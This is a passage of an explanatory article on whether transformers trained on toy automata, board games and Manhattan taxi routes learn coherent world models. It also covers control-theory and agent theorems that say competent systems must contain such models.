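# Sequence models that predict well while their implicit world models are incoherent

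## What a world model is and how a sequence model could have an incoherent one

A sequence model is a computer system that predicts the next item in a series from the items before it. The items may be words, moves in a board game, turns on a taxi route or positions of a planet. Over the past five years or so, several research groups have trained sequence models on small worlds whose rules they knew completely, then tested whether a model that predicts the series well also contains the rules that produced it. A model can pick a legal turn or move nearly every time and still fail a test of whether its predictions fit any single street map or board. Researchers call what they are looking for a *world model*, but they define the term differently, which is partly why their findings disagree.

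### Next-token prediction and transformers

The best-known sequence models are the large language models behind chatbots. As Jurafsky and Martin explain in *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In their example, the text is "so long and thanks for", and the model gives 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To write text, the system draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

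A neural network does the calculation, using many small computing units that multiply their inputs by adjustable numbers called weights. The network is trained by next-token prediction. Starting from random weights, it predicts the next token at each position in a long sequence, and a training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody supplies grammar or facts separately, so the network can only acquire them through these adjustments.

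Nearly all the models in this field are transformers, a design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017 for machine translation. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention combines the vector at each position with vectors from earlier positions. The top layer produces the probabilities for the next token. The vectors in between are the network's internal activity, and much of the debate about world models concerns what they contain.

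A transformer has access to the whole history at every step, and its design includes no dedicated component for summarizing the current state. If the network contains such a summary, it learned it during training. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, stress that we can infer little from the training objective about how a network meets it. The same prediction could come from a stored fragment of the training data, a rough statistical rule, or something closer to an understanding of the subject.

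### A walker on a line

The *state* of a world is everything about its present situation that affects what can happen next. In a board game, the state is roughly the position of the pieces and whose turn it is. For a taxi on its way somewhere, it is the current intersection and the destination. To check whether a network represents the state, an experimenter needs a world where the correct state is known.

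Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used a world about as small as they come. A walker stands on a line of five positions, starts at position 1, and at each step moves left, moves right or stays put. It cannot step off either end. This table is the entire world:

| Position | After "left" | After "stay" | After "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | illegal | 1 | 2 |
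| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | illegal |

Computer scientists call such a table a deterministic finite automaton. It has a finite set of states, a starting state, and a rule that determines, for every state and token, whether the token is legal and, if so, which state follows. "Deterministic" means that the rule leaves nothing to chance, though the choice of move can still be random. In the experiment, the training data were walks of 100 moves, with each move chosen uniformly at random from those legal at that point. The model received only the moves, not the positions.

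Many histories lead to the same position. "Right" ends at position 2, and so does "right, right, left". A model of the walker is *coherent* if it treats two histories alike exactly when they end at the same position.

Suppose a model sorts histories into only three groups: left end, right end and somewhere in the middle. These groups are enough to determine which moves are legal next, because positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same three moves, but they don't always determine which moves are legal after that. A walker at 2 that steps left reaches the end and can't legally step left again, while a walker at 3 can step left twice. A model that merges 2 with 3 can't distinguish these cases, so the best it can do is give the second step left an intermediate probability.

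This might not lower the model's score at all. A common test checks whether the move the model considers most probable is legal. Staying put is legal everywhere on the line, and so is undoing the last step, since the walker has just come from there. A model that follows either rule scores 100% without any information about position. Even a model that draws evenly from the three moves, regardless of history, produces a legal one about 90% of the time, because in the long run a random walker spends 4/13 of its time at the two ends, and only a third of the draws made there are illegal.

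The trained models that Vafa and colleagues examined had a perfect score of this kind on the five-position line, in all five network designs. The researchers then gave each position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained the models a little further on 100 labelled histories, and looked at the labels the models assigned to new histories. They repeated this many times with fresh labels to measure how consistently the models gave the same label to two histories ending at the same position. The transformer scored 0.48 on this measure and 0.68 on keeping different positions apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An LSTM, an older design that carries a running summary forward from token to token, scored 0.78 and 0.92, so the walker's world is not too hard to learn. In every design, positions with the same legal moves were more likely to share a label than positions with different ones,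 so the models tended to merge positions 2, 3 and 4 as described above.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines precisely when a model recovers the automaton. For a history *s* that leads to a state *q*, let *L*(*q*) be the set of all legal continuations from *q*, of any length. Let *M*(*s*) be the set of continuations that the model would generate after *s*, leaving out those with a negligible probability at any step. The model recovers the automaton if *M*(*s*) = *L*(*q*) for every state and every history leading to it. The paper proves that this holds exactly when, after every history, the next tokens to which the model gives non-negligible probability are exactly the legal ones.

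A sequence model can predict almost perfectly without tracking the underlying state. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, so a move is illegal only when its column is full. A model that gives each column a probability of one seventh, regardless of the previous moves, contains no information about the board. With 1,000 rows, it still predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classical result in automata theory, implies that some continuation distinguishes any two different states of an automaton with no redundant states. That continuation may be many moves long, so a test that checks only the next move can miss the difference. Vafa and colleagues designed their compression and distinction tests to check longer continuations.

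### Three things that "has a world model" can mean

The idea of an inner model is older than AI. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting, as Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a world model is often a component that engineers build to predict the next state. The sequence models discussed here have no such component, so any world model they have is implicit, and researchers must infer it from the models' outputs or internal activity.

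The term "world model" has no agreed definition, as Melanie Mitchell notes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025). She describes a scale from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, who ranks models by the questions they can answer. A look-up table answers only the questions stored in it. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow. Predicting their positions requires an orrery, a mechanical model with moving parts, and finding out what would happen if the Sun were heavier requires a simulator.

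For sequence models, most of the dispute comes down to three claims that are easy to run together:

- The current state can be read from the network's internal activity.
- The transitions between states can be recovered, so that "position 2, then right" leads to position 3.
- The model's outputs always agree with a single set of states and rules.

None of these guarantees the others, as the walker example shows. The walker's position is always one plus the number of rights minus the number of lefts. A network could compute that sum afresh at every step, and so have the current position available, without containing anything that links position 2 to position 3. A system can also produce flawless outputs with no internal state. Walks of up to ten moves have fewer than 90,000 histories, and a table listing the legal moves after each one would never make a mistake. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025),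 in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, use a similar table for tic-tac-toe to argue that perfect accuracy should not count as having a model. Their definition requires only the current state, in a form that a simple function can read off, and they leave the effects of actions for later work. Vafa and colleagues instead define recovery by outputs alone.

The remaining combination, sound contents with unsound outputs, has caused the most trouble in practice. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) argues that something like this happens in a transformer trained on routes through Manhattan, where the model has a faithful map but makes errors in locating the taxi on it. If this is right, incoherent outputs are not by themselves evidence of an incoherent map, though they still show that the model navigates incoherently. Whether "world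 model" means the map or the navigation is partly a choice of words, so it is safer to state which of the three claims each test bears on.

### Probes, interventions and heuristics

To find out whether a state can be read from a network's internal activity, researchers train a probe, which is a small classifier or regression. They run the network on many histories, record the vectors at some layer, and fit the probe to predict, say, the walker's position from the vector. If the probe also succeeds on histories left out of the fitting, the activity contains the information. But the input may already have contained it. The walker's position is a simple sum over its moves, so a probe fitted to the raw list of moves would find it too. Li and colleagues therefore count a world model as *learned* only if an equally simple function cannot extract it from the input.

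A successful probe also doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe reads. An intervention tests this by editing the internal activity. For example, one could alter the vector until the probe reads position 1 instead of position 3, then continue the calculation and see whether the probability of "left" drops sharply. Li and colleagues cite an early case, a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single unit tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote positive text when the experimenters fixed that unit at one value and negative text when they fixed it at another. The unit affected the output but could not determine the next character by itself, so it was at most a model of one aspect of the reviewer.

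The usual alternative explanation for good predictions is that the model uses heuristics, which are local rules that are often right, or right for only part of the task. Mitchell's example is a network that classified photographs of skin lesions and learned to treat a ruler as a sign of malignancy, because malignant lesions in its training photographs were more likely to have a ruler beside them. "Undo the last step" is a heuristic for the walker. Researchers call a collection of many such rules a bag of heuristics. Nothing forces the rules to agree with each other, so together they may not be consistent with any possible world.

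Beckmann and Queloz find evidence that rough rules and more principled mechanisms coexist in the same network. Quanta Magazine is therefore probably too strong in saying that today's generative models appear to learn bags of heuristics instead of world models. A successful probe also doesn't rule out heuristics elsewhere in the network.

### Why board games

Ordinary text is poorly suited to testing whether a model's world model is coherent, because nobody can write down the exact state of the world behind a paragraph of prose. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, proposed using chess instead, where the state is known exactly and the rules are fixed. They trained transformers only on lists of moves, each written as a starting square followed by an ending square.

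This notation lets researchers test whether a model tracks the board. They give it the opening moves of a game and the first half of the next move, such as "f1", where a white bishop stands. The next token should be the square the bishop moves to. If the model predicts g1, which no bishop on f1 could reach, it has probably failed to track which piece is on f1. If it predicts g2, where White still has a pawn, it has failed to track the pawn. The researchers also added occasional piece names to the training games so that they could prompt with "knight" and see which square the model predicted. After training on 200,000 games, the model named the square of a suitable piece every time.

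The evidence so far comes from models' outputs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used probes and interventions to look for a world model in a transformer's internal activity. They chose Othello, which has simpler rules than chess but far too many possible games for a network to memorise, and treated the board as the "world". The transformer received only the squares where players had placed discs. Othello has been the standard test case since.

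These small worlds matter beyond games because they bear on a broader claim, that any system with a specified kind of competence must contain a model of its environment. Several theorems conclude this, beginning with one by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970. A transformer that gives good directions without a coherent map could be a counterexample, or it could lack the competence that the theorems assume. That competence is often demanding and may include success across many goals or under disturbances, while these transformers learned only to continue sequences like those in their training data.

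## Why some theorems say that competent systems must contain a world model

A theorem that derives a world model from competence is a *necessity claim*. How much it proves depends on how much competence it assumes. Engineers proved one that applies to machines as simple as a heating controller, where simple arithmetic shows which part of the assumption matters.

### Holding a target when the plant changes

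Take a heated room. Let *x* be the number of degrees by which the room is warmer than the air outside, let *u* be the heater's output, and suppose the room loses heat at a rate of *a* times *x*. The temperature then changes at the rate

*x*′ = −*ax* + *u*

Control engineers call the room the plant. The controller sets the heater's output *u* to bring the temperature *x* to 10 and hold it there. The temperature stops changing when *x* = *u*/*a*, so if *a* = 1, a constant output of 10 achieves this exactly. If someone then opens a window and *a* rises to 1.25, the temperature settles at 8 because the controller doesn't respond to the change.

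Simple feedback reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Suppose the heater's output is 9 times the gap between 10 and the current temperature, so *u* = 9(10 − *x*). With *a* = 1, the room settles at 9. Raising the multiplier to 99 brings it to 9.9, but no multiplier brings it to 10, because at 10 the gap is zero and the heater would be off.

Integral control changes the output at a rate proportional to the gap: *u*′ = *k*(10 − *x*), where *k* is positive. The output rises while the room is too cold and falls while it is too warm, so the only possible resting point is *x* = 10, and the room reaches it for any positive *a*. The heater's output settles at 10 with the window shut and at 12.5 with it open, even though the window's state is not an input to the controller.

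The model in this controller is its integrator. The target is constant, so the rule that generates it is "don't change", and the integrator follows the same rule by holding its output when the gap is zero. To follow a target that rose and fell like a tide, the controller would need an oscillator with the same period. In both cases, the principle requires a model of the signal the controller has to follow, but not of the room.

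*The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (Francis and Wonham, 1975) proved this for linear systems with any number of variables. A controller that stays stable and keeps regulating its output despite small changes in the system's parameters must use feedback, and its feedback loop must contain a model of the dynamics of its targets and disturbances. The model is necessary because the controller has to succeed under changed parameters, a requirement called the *robustness condition*. Without this condition, the fixed heater would be a counterexample, since at *a* = 1 it has no error and no feedback loop to contain a model. A second paper, *The internal model principle of control theory* (Wonham and Francis, 1976), followed.

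*The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) restates the argument using only sets and functions, so it doesn't depend on linear equations. While tracking is perfect, the error signal is zero, so the controller receives no information from outside and its current state alone determines what it does next. If two different states of the outside world went with the same controller state, the controller would behave identically from then on in both cases. This is a contradiction if we count world states as different only when they eventually lead to different controller behaviour. The controller's states must therefore match the world's states one for one and change in step with them.

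This is a weak sense of "model". The Alignment Forum post *The internal model principle* points out that the controller and the world match trivially if we describe both so coarsely that each has a single state. The heated room is close to this trivial case because the signal it copies never changes. The matching is also symmetrical, so one could equally say that the world models the controller. The post's short answer to whether any of this applies to the world models of agents is "somewhere between 'sort of' and 'no'".

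### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem has a more sweeping title: "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." In their setting, a system is in one of several states, a regulator responds to that state, and the state and response together produce an outcome. A regulator is good if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is zero when the outcome is always the same.

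Suppose the regulator alternates between two responses to the same state. If the responses lead to different outcomes, mixing them can't make the outcome more predictable than always giving the better one would. If they lead to the same outcome, Conant and Ashby exclude the regulator as unnecessarily complex. Each remaining regulator gives exactly one response to each state, and Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to responses a model.

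However, the mapping can be constant. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection, referring to a 2021 discussion by Wentworth. A regulator that gives the same response in every state satisfies the theorem whenever that response is the best one, even though it contains no information about which state the system is in. The heater fixed at 10 would count as a model of a room in which *a* never changes. A heater that left the room at 8 forever would count too, because entropy measures only how steady the outcome is. Richens and colleagues argue that deterministic behavior is no meaningful evidence that an agent has a model of anything, which seems right.

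### New surroundings and new goals

Recent work on agents uses stronger forms of the robustness condition. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of distributional shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. A distributional shift is a change in how the environment behaves, such as a window being opened. A causal model also contains the direction of influence between variables, which isn't always needed for ordinary prediction.

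Suppose a lamp and a light sensor always switch on together. An agent can predict both perfectly without representing which one causes the other. But if someone tapes over the sensor, the lamp still works, and an agent that models the sensor as causing the lamp to switch on would wrongly predict that the lamp is off. Richens and colleagues use an abstract version of this case to argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one.

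Their own theorem concerns the less demanding ability, pursuing new goals. They contrast it with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 view that the world is its own best model and intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representation of it. Many AI agents since then have had no built-in model, and some of them perform a wide range of tasks, which lends support to Brooks's view. According to the theorem, such agents must still encode a model if they are competent enough.

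The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with a fixed probability *P*, and from any state, some sequence of actions can lead to any other. The walker on a line of five positions fits this description if the line is icy. For example, "right" from position 2 might lead to position 3 with probability 0.7 and otherwise leave the walker where it is. A step off either end also leaves it in place.

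The agent is a rule that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. It has full access to the current state and doesn't randomize. The simplest goals ask it to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action there, now, at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues build harder goals by putting simple ones in a sequence and joining sequences with "or". One of their examples is a maintenance robot that must either carry out a series of repair steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

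The theorem defines competence by a failure rate δ, the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of reaching a goal may fall short of the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed with probability at least 0.72. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth *n*, and this variety of goals plays the same role as the changing plant.

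A world model here means an estimate of every transition probability, with a limit on its error. This is more than having the current state available somewhere inside the network. Theorem 1 states that the agent's policy, the rule from histories and goals to actions, fully determines such an estimate *P̂*, with

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

A few values show how the bound behaves:

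| Depth *n* | Failure rate δ | Largest error if *P* = 0.5 | Largest error if *P* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.045 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.0065 |
| 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.0063 |
| 5,001 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0006 |

The bound of 0.71 guarantees nothing, because when the true value is 0.5, no guess between 0 and 1 can be wrong by more than 0.5. A perfect agent limited to goals of depth 2 might therefore reveal nothing about such a transition. The bound starts to be informative at depth 50 with a 4% failure rate. Greater depth can also make up for unreliability. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 501 must encode roughly as good a model as one that comes within 4% of the best at depth 50.

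The permitted error can be larger than the probability of a rare transition. For a transition with probability 0.001, the error permitted at depth 50 is more than six times that probability, so an agent can meet the competence condition at that depth without encoding that the transition exists.

### Reading a probability off the agent's choices

The proof consists of an algorithm that questions the agent. To estimate how likely "right" is to take the walker from position 2 to position 3, the algorithm uses goals about ten attempts. In each attempt the walker goes to position 2 and steps right, and the attempt succeeds if it lands on 3. The goal offers two options:

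- Begin by moving right, then have at most *k* of the ten attempts succeed.
- Begin by moving left, then have more than *k* of them succeed.

The opening move only commits the walker to one of two bets and has no effect on the ice. Travel between attempts doesn't matter either, because there is no deadline and the walker can always get back to position 2 eventually. The number of successes therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in ten tosses of a biased coin, and the better bet depends only on *P* and *k*.

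With *P* = 0.7, the chance of at most six successes in ten attempts is about 0.35, and the chance of at most seven is about 0.62. An optimal agent therefore starts with "left" for every *k* up to 6 and switches to "right" at *k* = 7. The algorithm places its estimate half a step below the switch, at 6.5/10 = 0.65. A less competent agent, with δ = 0.5, could switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving estimates of 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75. More attempts make the scale finer but require a deeper goal. Ten attempts already require a depth of 21, with one sub-goal for the opening move and two for each attempt.

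Repeating this for every transition recovers the whole model. The algorithm needs only the agent's first actions toward each goal it uses. The agent has to be competent only at this small family of goals, rather than at every goal of depth *n*.

In the paper's title, "contain" means that the information is in the policy and that an outsider who asks the right questions can extract it. The theorem does not show that the agent uses the information to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, or that its internal activity is organized like a map. A table that listed the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem, and one could recover the transition probabilities from it. Anyone who denies that a look-up table can be a world model will therefore need more than Theorem 1 to conclude that an agent has one.

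The theorem is still stronger than the older representation theorems it resembles. Those theorems, such as the one Leonard Savage published in the 1950s, show that an agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms of rationality acts as if it had beliefs and preferences. The beliefs may be false, and one can sometimes assign beliefs even to an agent that acts at random. Richens and colleagues assume competence instead of rationality, and they recover how the environment actually works. Competence is measurable, but it is disputed whether the sequence models trained on routes and games have the kind the theorem assumes.

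### Agents that pursue only the next step

At *n* = 1 the formula gives no usable limit because short-sighted agents need no model, not because the proof is too weak to find one. Theorem 2 shows that even an optimal *myopic* agent, whose goals must come true immediately after its first action, reveals nothing about the probability of any given transition.

An optimal myopic policy amounts to a table that lists, for each state and each set of desired next states, an action most likely to lead to one of them. If all actions have the same effect, every action is equally good, so any such table is optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are. The table therefore can't rule out any value of *P* between 0 and 1.

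An optimal myopic agent on the ice needs a good move for getting from position 2 to position 3, but it doesn't need the probability that the move will work. Such probabilities start to matter when it has to compare courses of action over several steps. Theorem 2 doesn't apply directly to next-token prediction, because a network that outputs probabilities is doing something different from an agent that only picks the best action.

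### What the experiment recovered

Richens and colleagues tried the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results in any state. They trained agents on random sequences of 500 to 10,000 steps, ten agents for each length, and queried them with goals of maximum depth 10 to 600. They used a simpler algorithm than the one in the proof. It has the agent choose between a run of successes and a run of failures, and varies the lengths of the runs.

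For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the estimates had an average error of 0.066 at depth 10 and 0.034 at depth 50. For agents trained on only 500 steps, the average error was 0.171 at depth 10 and still 0.155 at depth 600. Deeper goals recover what the agent has learned more precisely, including anything it has learned wrongly.

All these agents violated the theorem's main assumption. At every depth and amount of training, there were some goals on which the failure rate was 1, meaning that the agent had no chance of success where an optimal agent had some. With δ = 1, the bound in Theorem 1 gives no guarantee. Recovery still worked, and the average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. A low average failure rate over deep goals appears to be enough in practice, at least in a small environment.

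The test agents were model-based, meaning that each estimated the transition probabilities from its training data and planned with those estimates. The extraction algorithm had access only to the agents' choices, so its success shows that it can recover a model that an agent already has. The experiment can't show that agents without a built-in model acquire one, and the argument that they do depends on the theorem.

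### Randomness and hidden states

Real agents often randomize and rarely observe the full state of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both situations. For agents that randomize, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two bets would always achieve at least half the best possible chance of success, yet nothing could be learned from its choices.

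Below one half, the agent must favour the better bet whenever the difference between the two is large enough, so the point where its preference changes still gives bounds on the probability. These bounds are looser, though. For *P* = 0.5, δ = 0.04 and 25 attempts, the error is at most about 0.18, compared with about 0.10 for an agent that doesn't randomize.

The extension to hidden states holds even in a world where every state produces the same observation, so the agent can never tell where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals still refer to the true states. With no deadline, the agent can satisfy them by acting at random until it has made its ten attempts. Its only real decision is the opening bet, and it needs to know the odds to bet well. It may even achieve a goal without being able to detect that it has.

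If the goals referred to observations instead, the conclusion would fail. In a world where everything looks the same, an agent could be optimal without any information about the transitions. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if speed were rewarded, since wandering would no longer be optimal. The theorem for hidden states therefore depends heavily on an unusual way of setting goals, and it gives no reason for confidence about agents that have to work out where they are from incomplete evidence.

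A third result in the same paper is probably more useful. The goals in the original proof combine an enormous number of alternatives, because a goal like "at most seven successes in ten" covers every order in which the successes could come. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, such as "three successes in a row or five failures in a row", so less general agents must also encode a model. For agents that don't randomize and have a failure rate below one half, the error then falls roughly as (log *n*)/*n*, which is faster than the 1/√*n* of the general bound in Theorem 1.

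### Competence in pieces

All these results assume one failure rate that covers a whole family of goals. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that no imperfect agent can stay within such a rate as goals get deeper. If an agent's chance of achieving some goal is 5% below the best possible chance, and it has to achieve that goal repeatedly, returning to the start each time, the shortfalls multiply. After 14 repetitions the agent has less than half the best possible chance, and after 45 it has less than a tenth. For any failure rate below 1, some goal is deep enough that the agent will exceed it.

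This undermines the idea that one can make the recovered model as accurate as one likes by going deeper while δ stays the same. It doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which fixes the depth first. But the proof covers only agents without memory, whose actions depend only on the current state and the goal. Theorem 1 also allows agents with memory, which need not repeat the same mistake on every round.

Lu and colleagues propose certifying one transition at a time. They use goals whose best possible chance of success depends on a single transition probability, and check whether the agent's choices on those goals are consistent with a low failure rate. If they are, the error in the estimate of that probability after *N* attempts is at most

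1 / (2(*N* + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ*P*(1 − *P*) / (1 − 2δ)

for any δ below one half. With *P* = 0.5, δ = 0.04 and 50 attempts, this comes to about 0.02, whereas Theorem 1 gives about 0.07 for the same number of attempts. The second term doesn't shrink as attempts accumulate, so beyond about two thousand of them Theorem 1 gives the tighter limit. For the moderately deep goals that an actual agent might manage, the new bound is clearly better.

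The certifier needs to know the true transition probability, or have a good estimate of it, before starting. The procedure works out a range of probabilities that would make the agent's choices reasonable, and issues a certificate only if the true value lies within it. Part of the accuracy therefore comes from leaving out the cases that fail this test. The method can be used to audit an agent in a simulator or another well-understood setting, but not to learn how an unfamiliar world works by querying an agent that operates there.

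In one demonstration, Lu and colleagues used a 625-cell maze and an agent that planned with an incomplete model built from its own experience. They placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the audit, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent fetched the key and reached the door by nearly optimal routes, but when its task was to write on the paper, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

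Failures are much harder to interpret than successes. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a world with different transition probabilities in which the same behaviour would count as competent. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't show which model, if any, the agent contains. The failures could come from a wrong model or from poor planning with an accurate one, so Lu and colleagues make no claim about transitions that fail their audit.

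## Taxi routes in Manhattan

The best-known models that predict well without a coherent world model are transformers that give driving directions in Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues trained them for *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (NeurIPS 2024). Nearly every turn the models predict is legal. But when two routes with the same destination reach the same corner, the models often make different predictions about what may come next.

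### The city as an automaton

The researchers started with records of New York taxi rides from early 2014. They removed duplicates and rides outside Manhattan, which left about 3.4 million, and matched each pickup and dropoff to the nearest intersection on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A typical intersection has two exits. Each street leaves its intersection in one of eight compass directions, and no two leave the same intersection in the same direction, so a direction such as "NE" identifies the next street.

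A training sequence gives the origin, the destination, the directions one by one and an end marker. The taxi records contain only the endpoints of each ride, so the researchers had to generate the routes themselves. They did this in three ways:

- *Shortest paths* connect the endpoints of each taxi ride by the shortest route.
- *Noisy shortest paths* do the same after adding random delays to the streets, as traffic would. The researchers drew 50 sets of delays, so the same ride can produce several routes.
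- *Random walks* ignore the taxi records. Each starts at a random intersection and takes random legal turns for between 3 and 100 steps, and its destination is wherever it stops.

The researchers trained a small and a large transformer on each set of routes, both using the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-2, and kept the one that better predicted routes held out of training.

| Training set | Sequences | Tokens | Model kept | Passes through the data |
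|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 120 million | 89.3 million weights, 12 layers | until it began to overfit |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion weights, 48 layers | 5 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion weights, 48 layers | 1 |

The random-walk model is much larger than the shortest-path model and had about 39 times as much data, so any difference between them could have several causes. The noisy-shortest-path model is a better comparison. It is the same size as the random-walk model and processed more tokens in total, about 8.4 billion, because it went through its data five times.

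A ride's state includes its destination as well as the current intersection, because the end marker is legal only at the destination. This gives 4,580² states, or about 21 million, plus one for finished rides.

The models perform very well by ordinary standards. Given origins and destinations never paired in training, they produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. The shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible 97% of the time.

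### Why nearly exact prediction can leave the map out

This kind of success seems sufficient, given the equivalence mentioned earlier between exact next-token prediction and recovery of the automaton. Vafa and colleagues state that equivalence as Proposition 2.3, and the proof is short. A route is legal if each turn is legal where it occurs. A model that correctly identifies the legal turns after every history can therefore generate every legal route one turn at a time. It can't generate an illegal route, because it would have to produce an illegal turn at some point. Conversely, a single turn is a continuation of length one, so a model that gets all continuations right also gets the next turns right.

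However, the proposition covers only perfect prediction. The Connect-4 example with 1,000 rows shows how little we can conclude from near-perfect prediction. Each of the seven columns holds between 0 and 1,000 discs, so there are 1,001⁷ combinations of column heights. No column is full in 1,000⁷ of them, so every move is legal in (1,000/1,001)⁷, or about 99.3%, of the combinations. This is why a model that ignores the board scores more than 99%.

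The Myhill–Nerode theorem explains why the next-move score can miss differences between states. Call two histories equivalent if every continuation is either legal after both or illegal after both. The theorem states that a finite automaton can describe a set of legal sequences if and only if the histories fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and that the smallest such automaton has one state per class. Even the shortest continuation that separates two of its states can be very long. For example, suppose two Connect-4 boards with 1,000 rows are identical except that the first column is empty on one and holds a single disc on the other. Telling them apart takes 1,000 more discs in that column, because the last disc fits only on the board where the column started empty.

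Vafa and colleagues define the *Myhill–Nerode interior* of two states as the set of continuations that are legal from both. The *boundary* consists of continuations that are legal from one state but become illegal from the other only at the last token. For the walker on a line of five positions, "left" is in the interior of positions 3 and 2 because it is legal from both. "Left, left" is on the boundary because it is legal from 3 but takes a walker at 2 off the end.

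### The compression and distinction tests

The two tests compare a model's boundaries with the true ones. This requires a rule for when a model *accepts* a continuation, since a transformer gives every token at least a tiny probability. Vafa and colleagues say a model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above a threshold, ε, of 0.01.

The compression test uses two histories that end in the same state, so the true boundary between them is empty. The researchers pick a random intersection, a random destination and a random number of steps, then trace two different routes of that length backwards from the intersection. They sample 30 complete continuations from the model after one history and check whether the model also accepts them after the other. The pair scores 1 if the model accepts all 30 and 0 otherwise.

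The distinction test uses histories that end in different states and gives two scores. *Recall* is the share of continuations in the true boundary that the model accepts after the history that allows them and rejects after the one that doesn't. *Precision* is the share of the model's own boundary that agrees with the map. Listing every continuation is infeasible, so the researchers worked out the true boundary from continuations of five turns and sampled the model's boundary 30 times.

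A model needs to pass both the compression and distinction tests. The Connect-4 model that ignores the board makes the same prediction after every history, so it has a perfect compression score but zero distinction recall. A model that made a unique set of predictions for each history could distinguish all states and still fail the compression test.

### What the models scored

The table gives all the Manhattan results, with standard errors of at most 0.02. The next-token test measures how often the most probable direction is legal. The probe is a linear model that predicts the current intersection from the network's last layer.

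| Model | Next-token test | Current-state probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained transformer | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

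The two models trained on shortest paths fail every test except the older ones, but their low distinction scores are partly a result of successful training. A perfect predictor of shortest paths would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination. Because the automaton allows that turn, the predictor would miss much of the true boundary and would also separate states by turns that are legal in both.

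Compression is a fairer test for these models because the shortest route from an intersection doesn't depend on how the taxi reached it. Many of the randomly generated histories still don't look like shortest paths. Vafa and colleagues used only histories in which the model gave every turn a probability above 1%, which should remove the strangest ones.

The random-walk model passes the distinction test almost perfectly and fails only the compression test. It almost never confuses two places, but it often treats one place as several. Its training data doesn't explain this failure, because random walks include every legal turn. Where a random walk goes next depends on its position, its destination and the number of steps already taken, but not on the particular streets behind it. The two histories in each pair have the same length, so an ideal predictor would treat them identically and score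 1 on compression.

Comparing only the next turn would have hidden this failure, because the random-walk model then scores 1.00 on compression. The failure also seems reproducible. Beckmann and colleagues later remeasured compression for the three kinds of training data and got 0.10, 0.05 and 0.52.

### How bad is a compression score of 0.50?

A pair fails if the model disagrees on even one of 30 continuations, so the model can score 0.50 while contradicting itself on far fewer than half of them.

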